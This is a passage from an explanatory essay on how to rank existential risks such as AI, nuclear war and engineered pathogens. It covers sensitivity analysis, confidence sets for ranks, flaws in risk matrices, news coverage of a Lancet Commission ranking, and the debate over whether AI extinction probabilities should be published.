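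The example with two changes shows why both are useful. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI figure should be 3.2% instead of 2.13% and, independently, an even chance that the nuclear figure should be 2.67% instead of 4%. Let Y be 1 if AI ranks first and 0 otherwise. AI ranks first only if both changes are right, which has a 1 in 4 chance, so the variance of Y is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the AI figure should be higher, AI's chance of ranking first is 1/2; otherwise it is 0. These two equally likely values have a variance of 1/16, so the AI figure's first-order index is (1/16) ÷ (3/16), or 1/3.

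The nuclear figure also has an index of one third. The remaining third comes from the interaction between the two figures, so each has a total index of two thirds. Changing one input at a time had suggested that neither figure mattered.

In the pairwise test, if the estimates for AI and nuclear weapons are uncorrelated, the variance of the gap between them is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. AI contributes 2.25 of that, or 69%, so studying AI would do more to firm up the order than studying nuclear war, if both were equally easy to learn about. In *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index*, 83% of the uncertainty about ranks came from the weights and only 16% from noise in the data, so better shipping data would have done little to settle that ranking.

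The usual calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. If the correlation in the pairwise test is 0.6, the variance of the gap falls to 1.45, and dividing AI's variance of 2.25 by it gives a "share" of 155%. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use AI models, had a similar problem. One of its inputs had a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48, which is impossible with independent inputs because the total includes the first-order part. The report attributes this to correlated inputs and treats the figures as approximate. Inputs to existential risk estimates are also correlated. For example, a person who expects AI to advance quickly will probably also expect less time to make it safe.

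This sort of full analysis is also difficult in practice. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) calls it "invasive", because the analyst has to model every source of uncertainty explicitly. If she gives an input too narrow a range, its index will be small however important the input is. In the nuclear chain, for example, someone who was sure that soot would cool the planet might vary that step only between 85% and 95%, and would conclude that the dispute about smoke hardly matters.

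### Three kinds of uncertainty

A spread of "1.5 orders of magnitude" can describe three things that people often confuse. The first is disagreement, meaning how much panelists' answers differ. The second is sampling error, meaning how much the panel's median would change if the organisers had recruited other people from the same population. The third is uncertainty about the world, meaning how wide a range of risk levels the evidence allows.

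The same figures give very different answers depending on which question the analyst is asking. If 88 superforecasters estimated both risks, with the spreads used in the pairwise test and a correlation of 0.6 between each person's two estimates, then the 72% is the share of them who think AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. That share would stay at about 72% even if the organisers recruited a hundred times as many people.

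Sampling error does shrink as the panel grows. For a bell curve and a reasonably large panel of n people,

standard error of the median ≈ 1.25 × σ ÷ √n

With 88 people, the standard error of the median is 0.20 orders of magnitude for AI and 0.13 for nuclear weapons. Even if we ignore the correlation, the standard error of the gap is √(0.20² + 0.13²), or about 0.24, and the gap of 0.71 is nearly three times that. If these were the true medians of all superforecasters, about 99.8% of new panels of the same size would put AI first. So the order of the medians could be almost certain to hold in a new sample even though more than a quarter of the panel disagrees with it.

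Neither the 65% nor the 72% is the probability that AI is more dangerous. If all 88 people had copied their estimates from the same mistaken book, there would be no disagreement or sampling error, but the estimates would still be wrong. A panel can also disagree widely about something that one member could settle by looking it up. To interpret either number as uncertainty about the world, an analyst has to argue that the spread of opinion is a fair guide to how much uncertainty the evidence leaves. It may be the best guide available, but it leaves out errors that the whole panel shares.

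Adding panelists will reduce sampling error. Discussion can reduce disagreement among panelists, especially if they have read the question differently. Only new evidence or better arguments can reduce uncertainty about the world.

### Confidence sets for ranks

Statisticians can deal with sampling error in a ranking more carefully by calculating a 95% confidence set for a rank. This is a range of places, such as "second to fourth", from a procedure whose ranges contain the true rank at least 95% of the time.

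In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2020), Mogstad, Romano and colleagues explain the method by ranking five areas of the United States on how well poor children from each area do later in life.

| Area | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence set for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
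| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

Trenton's set of possible ranks comes from the differences between Trenton and each of the other four areas, with a margin of error wide enough to cover all four differences at once. Linton is clearly higher and Albany is clearly lower. Gordon and Jordan are not clearly either, so Trenton could be second, third or fourth. In general, if N⁻ of the p items in a list are clearly above a given item and N⁺ are clearly below it, its set runs from N⁻ + 1 to p − N⁺.

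Testing the difference between two estimates is better than checking whether their ranges overlap. Suppose one estimate is 10, give or take 3, and another is 15, give or take 3. The ranges overlap between 12 and 13. But if the errors are independent, the difference is 5, give or take 4.2, so the second is clearly higher. When the same people estimate both threats, their errors are usually correlated, which narrows the margin further. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), a guide to free software for these methods, uses a standard error for each difference that has the same form as the denominator of the pairwise formula.

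The right confidence set depends on what the reader wants to know. A set for one item's rank can be narrower than one that must cover every item's rank at once, and a third kind lists all the items that could belong at the top. Chetverikov and colleagues work out all three for the mathematics scores of 37 countries in PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could be in the true top five, while Colombia was clearly last. For a government that can work on only two threats, a list of every threat that could be in the top two would be more useful than a range for each.

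A common shortcut is the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new panel of 88 from the original 88, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, then ranks the threats again and repeats this many times. The OECD has used a version of it to report ranges of ranks for PISA. Mogstad and colleagues show that with more than two items, these ranges can miss the true rank more often than they should. Earlier work found that they do badly when some items are close together, which is when a reader most needs the range. The method in *csranks* avoids the problem by simulating the errors in the differences between items instead of resampling the ranks.

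Chandra and Xie (2025) explain in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* that the standard theory for large samples doesn't apply to ranks because ranks are whole numbers. A tiny change in an estimate usually leaves a rank alone but sometimes moves it by a full place. Bayesian ranges also have a weakness, since they depend on a prior that people may not agree on. Chandra and Xie propose a method that simulates the noise behind the data and keeps its stated accuracy in samples of any size.

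Panels on existential risk are small, so their rankings need a test that works on small samples. If panellists are asked only to name the most likely cause of extinction, the organiser can use an exact test from *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024), which applies it to political parties in polls. Suppose 9 people in a panel of 20 choose AI, 5 choose nuclear war and 6 choose something else. If AI and nuclear war were equally popular in the wider population, each of the 14 people who chose one of them would have been equally likely to choose either. The chance of at least 9 of them choosing AI would then be 21%, which is too high to conclude that AI ranks above nuclear war. With 200 people and the same shares, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000.

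The XPT's experts gave median extinction risks of 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear weapons, a gap of 0.74 orders of magnitude, slightly wider than the superforecasters'. But the AI figure comes from 29 people and the nuclear one from only 14. With the same assumed spreads, the standard error of the gap is roughly 0.48, twice the superforecasters', so the gap is only 1.5 standard errors, too small for 95% confidence. If these were the only two threats on the list, the superforecasters' answers would put AI first, but the experts' answers would leave both at "first or second".

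Even the narrower result assumes that the organisers drew their panel at random from a larger group. But they recruited volunteers, so a confidence set can't show how the order would change if the people who declined had taken part.

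## How to report a ranking and its uncertainty

The Lancet Commission ranked its threats twice, first by whether they could end humanity and then by avoidable loss of healthy life. A headline has room for only one ranking, and McIntyre (2026) used the extinction ranking for *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100*. But his article puts climate change, armed conflict and pandemics at the top of the list, which matches neither of the Commission's rankings. His introduction describes all 17 threats, including obesity and poor schooling, as ones that could end humanity, and he never mentions that the Commission thinks extinction is unlikely.

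The German broadcaster n-tv used the other order. In *Die größten Gefahren für die Menschheit*, Stoppel (2026) opens by saying that AI and nuclear war could in theory wipe out humanity, but that the Commission considers quite different threats even more consequential. Both versions have some basis, since malicious AI is in the top tier and obesity has more than twice the avoidable burden of malicious AI.

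A 2026 column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 is headlined *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* ("The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity"). It cites 10.4 billion DALYs for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict as evidence, but these are expected losses, which don't show how likely either threat is to kill everyone. The claim may still be true. The XPT superforecasters thought extinction from AI was five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, although they were asked about AI in general, not only its malicious use.

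Some headlines omitted nuclear war. Kommersant's *The Lancet* (2026) has the full headline, in English, "The Lancet: AI could destroy humanity by 2100". Euronews gave one article two titles, and the one that names only AI is *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026).

News coverage preserved the two tiers better. The headline of IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026) includes both, adding that two of the 17 have "extinction potential". Reports often put the low likelihood of extinction below the headline. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) mentions it just below, and *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026), from the Bangladeshi site bdnews24, mentions it in the first sentence. Coverage was less reliable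 about the age of the forecasts. Anderson dates them to 2022, but Cribb describes the Commission's projection as based on "current data".

### The same four threats in different formats

Some of these mistakes are easier to make in some formats than in others. The table below shows the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 in three formats. The ranges are meant to cover the true risk about two-thirds of the time. They use the same assumed spreads as the earlier simulation, and assume a factor of two either way for natural causes other than pathogens.

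| Threat | Numbered list | Median | Range | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 0.38% | 0.012% to 12% | 1 to 2 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 0.074% | 0.007% to 0.7% | 1 to 3 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3 | 0.01% | 0.001% to 0.1% | 2 to 4 |
| Natural causes | 4 | 0.0043% | 0.002% to 0.009% | 3 to 4 |

The numbered list is the easiest to remember, but it hides how uneven the gaps between the medians are.

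Grouping threats into tiers avoids ranking those that are close together, but the tiers depend on the chosen cutoff. A cutoff of 0.05% puts both AI and nuclear weapons in the top tier, while a cutoff of 0.1% leaves only AI. Readers may also rank the threats within a tier, as several headlines did with the Lancet's top two.

Ranges show how much the threats overlap, but they need a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width. On an ordinary scale from 0% to 12%, drawn 12 centimetres wide, the range for nuclear weapons would fit into the first 7 millimetres, and the range for natural causes would be invisible. But many readers find logarithmic scales difficult. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same death figures on one scale or the other. When asked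 a basic question about the graph, 84% of those shown the ordinary scale answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown the logarithmic one. Printing the numbers next to the bars should help.

A pairwise table gives the chance that one threat is really likelier than another.

| Chance that the row is likelier than the column | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Natural causes |
|---|---|---|---|
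| AI | 65% | 81% | 90% |
| Nuclear weapons | – | 73% | 88% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 64% |

The possible places in the first table come from these chances. One threat counts as clearly above another only if the chance is at least 80%. With a threshold of 95%, every threat could be anywhere from first to fourth. The pairwise table contains the most information about the order, but with 17 threats it would have 136 entries, so it belongs in an appendix. Possible places are a good compromise for the front page, with the medians next to them to show how large each risk is.

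All four threats would fall in the same cell of the UK register's grid, in the lowest band for likelihood and the highest for impact.

### What Cox proved about risk grids

A grid can do worse than produce ties. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that it can put risks in exactly the wrong order. Suppose probability and harm both run from 0 to 1, and a grid splits each at 0.5. It rates a risk "low" if both are in the lower half and "medium" if only one is. Suppose also that worse events are rarer, so that

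probability = 0.75 − harm

| Harm | Probability | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

Every "low" risk on this line has a higher expected harm than every "medium" risk, with 0.125 as the dividing value. An official who dealt with the medium risks first would therefore do worse than one who chose the order at random.

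Cox also worked out which ways of colouring a grid avoid such contradictions. He required only that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one. This rules out red cells in the lowest likelihood band. That band goes down to zero, so it includes risks so unlikely that their expected harm is smaller than that of some green risks, however many people they would kill. This is a serious problem for extinction, which usually falls in the lowest band. A 0.19% chance of extinction can be a top priority only if its cell is red, but then a one-in-a-billion accident in the same cell becomes a top priority too.

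Defenders of grids accept the arithmetic but think better design can limit the errors. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine 2012) recommends logarithmic scales. If each band covers a factor of ten, officials can add the two band numbers to get a rough score for expected harm. Two risks whose scores differ by two or more are always in the right order. If the scores differ by one, the risk with the lower score could still have up to ten times the expected harm. *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (Duijm 2015) discusses an alternative, a diagram with continuous scales instead of bands.

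Cox accepts that grids do better when the likelier events are also the more harmful ones. For the threats here, the deadlier outcomes are usually rarer, so calling his example extreme is a weak defence of grids. A grid for existential risks would also need logarithmic bands down to at least one in a million, and a chart of ranges is simpler than that.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Organisations may leave out ranges because they worry that readers will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw a statement noticed that the figure was uncertain,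 but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague wording, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

Ranges can also improve decisions. In three experiments in *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), people played the manager of a road maintenance company who had to decide whether to pay for salting the roads. Those who saw the uncertainty in the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. People did best when they also got advice on what to do, although advice alone didn't help.

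*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that error ranges mostly had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while reports of disagreement among scientists mostly had negative ones. Much of the uncertainty about AI is disagreement of this kind. The Commission was still right to give both the superforecasters' 0.4% and the specialists' 3%, because an average would have hidden the disagreement, which is the main thing a reader needs to know about the estimate. But it would help to explain the reasons for the disagreement, such as different views on how quickly AI could become dangerous.

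These findings may not carry over to estimates of extinction risk. Official statistics and temperature forecasts have much narrower ranges than 0.012% to 12%, and a reader could reasonably take a range that wide to mean that nobody knows the risk.

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, discuss this reaction using an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. Policymakers and journalists tend to reduce such a range to its middle or one of its ends, or to ignore the risk because so little seems to be known about it. Rowe and Beard think the high upper end is a reason to give the risk more attention. At a constant 7% a year, an accidental war before 2100 would be almost certain. Their advice works well for a threat whose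 upper end has stayed high despite decades of study. But if officials applied it to every threat, the least studied ones would rank first simply because nobody had tried to narrow their ranges.

### Stating confidence separately from likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports both likelihood and confidence for many of its findings. It expresses likelihood in words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Confidence reflects how much evidence there is and how far experts agree about it. In 2013, for example, the IPCC said with "medium confidence" that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years.

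*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how people in 24 countries and 17 languages understood the IPCC's probability terms. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and they interpreted them more accurately when the numerical range appeared beside the term. The terms are also too coarse for extinction risks, because all four of the superforecasters' medians count as "exceptionally unlikely" although the highest is nearly 90 times the lowest.

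The confidence rating is more useful. Rowe and Beard propose attaching one to every estimate of existential risk, and they expect it to be higher for asteroids than for AI. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters both put extinction from natural causes other than pathogens at about 0.004%, and the geological record supports them, so that estimate might deserve medium confidence. The two groups' estimates for engineered pathogens differ by a factor of about 100, so confidence there should be low. A publisher has to explain that low confidence doesn't mean low risk. If confidence in the 0.38% estimate for AI is low, the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

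Rowe and Beard also want to grade the methods behind estimates, as medical researchers grade clinical evidence. Frequencies from past events would rank highest, followed by structured methods such as Delphi, simple surveys of experts, a single expert's opinion, and an intuitive guess. On this scale the superforecasters' estimates rank above Ord's. But an estimate with a high grade can still be inaccurate. The two estimates of how often enormous eruptions happen differ by a factor of 65, even though both come from the geological record and would get the same high grade.

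Their simplest proposal is to state what an estimate is for. A government that only wants to set priorities may need only the order of the threats, while an insurer needs their probabilities. Some numbers are not forecasts. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which compounds to nearly 10% a century. Rowe and Beard explain that he chose it as the highest rate he thought anyone could justify for discounting the welfare of future generations. Listing it as his forecast would misrepresent him.

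### Whether to publish the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities, however carefully someone reports them. There are no similar past events to calculate a frequency from and no tested theory like the physics of asteroid orbits. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster who does well on elections is also good at estimating the chance of extinction. They think expressing speculation as a percentage makes it look better founded than it is. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a similar objection. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) quotes her as calling estimates of 10% or 20% unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them.

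Ezra Karger replies, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that people who make decisions about AI rely on forecasts anyway but rarely state them. At congressional hearings, for instance, speakers assume that the risk is large enough to matter without giving a figure. Published estimates let people say whether they are more or less worried than the panel and explain why. Some critics of the numbers make their own forecasts. According to 凤凰网, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate unscientific and then put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which is sensible only if an invasion is very unlikely.

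An invented example shows where each argument works. Suppose a rule would slow down AI, delay new medicines and so cost 100,000 lives, but would also cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the rule saves more lives than it costs if

p × 10% × 8 billion > 100,000

which means p above 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. The superforecasters' estimate is 30 times that and the experts' is 240 times, so the famous disagreement between them makes no difference to this decision.

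Karger is right that a government that rejects the rule because the estimates are unreliable is still acting as if the risk were below 1 in 8,000, or as if the rule wouldn't work. But the public's estimate was above that threshold when people answered in percentages (2%) and below it when they answered in odds (1 in 30 million). If a change of wording also cut the superforecasters' estimate by more than a factor of 30, their figures wouldn't justify the rule either. Karger admits in the same interview that nobody yet knows how to elicit such low probabilities, and so concedes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the estimates in this kind of calculation.

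He also compares the forecasts to surveys of economists' expectations about inflation, which go back to the 1960s. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because economists regularly find out whether they were right about inflation and can correct their methods, while nobody will learn from the outcome of an extinction forecast. Repeating the XPT every few years would show how opinion was changing, but not whether it was getting more accurate.

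Unreliable estimates are a problem for opponents of regulation as well. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the blog's former address, the reader Aryeh Englander objects that people who distrust the forecasts can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would increase the risk. He agrees that governments should look for policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That is good advice where such policies exist, but it doesn't settle what to do about a rule like the one above, which is justified only if the risk is real.

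Publishing a rough order is easier to justify than publishing exact probabilities. If the superforecasters' figure for AI were 30 times too high, the corrected figure would still be more than 100 times Ord's figure for asteroids, but well below the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons. A publisher therefore needs much weaker evidence to defend ranking AI above asteroids than to defend ranking it above nuclear weapons.

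### A short reporting standard

Readers can judge a ranking if its publisher states eight things alongside it. The table lists them for the list of four threats.

| What to state | The superforecasters' list |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left alive |
| Date | By 2100 |
| Panel | Volunteers with good records on short-range questions; 88 estimated the risk from AI, and a smaller group answered about pathogens |
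| Wording | Answers in percentages, with no examples of rare events for comparison |
| Aggregation rule | Median |
| Age of the data | Mostly June to October 2022, with pathogens in a survey soon afterwards |
| Assumptions that reverse the order | Nuclear weapons pass AI if the date is 2030, or if the outcome is the death of 10% of humanity; engineered pathogens pass nuclear weapons if the panel is the experts |
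| Pairs that can't be separated | AI and nuclear weapons, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, engineered pathogens and natural causes (less than 80% sure of each order, with the spreads assumed above) |

The publisher should also write a one-sentence summary, so that headline writers don't have to write their own. For this list, it could be "In 2022, forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4% from AI and 0.07% from nuclear weapons, but they could easily have the order wrong."
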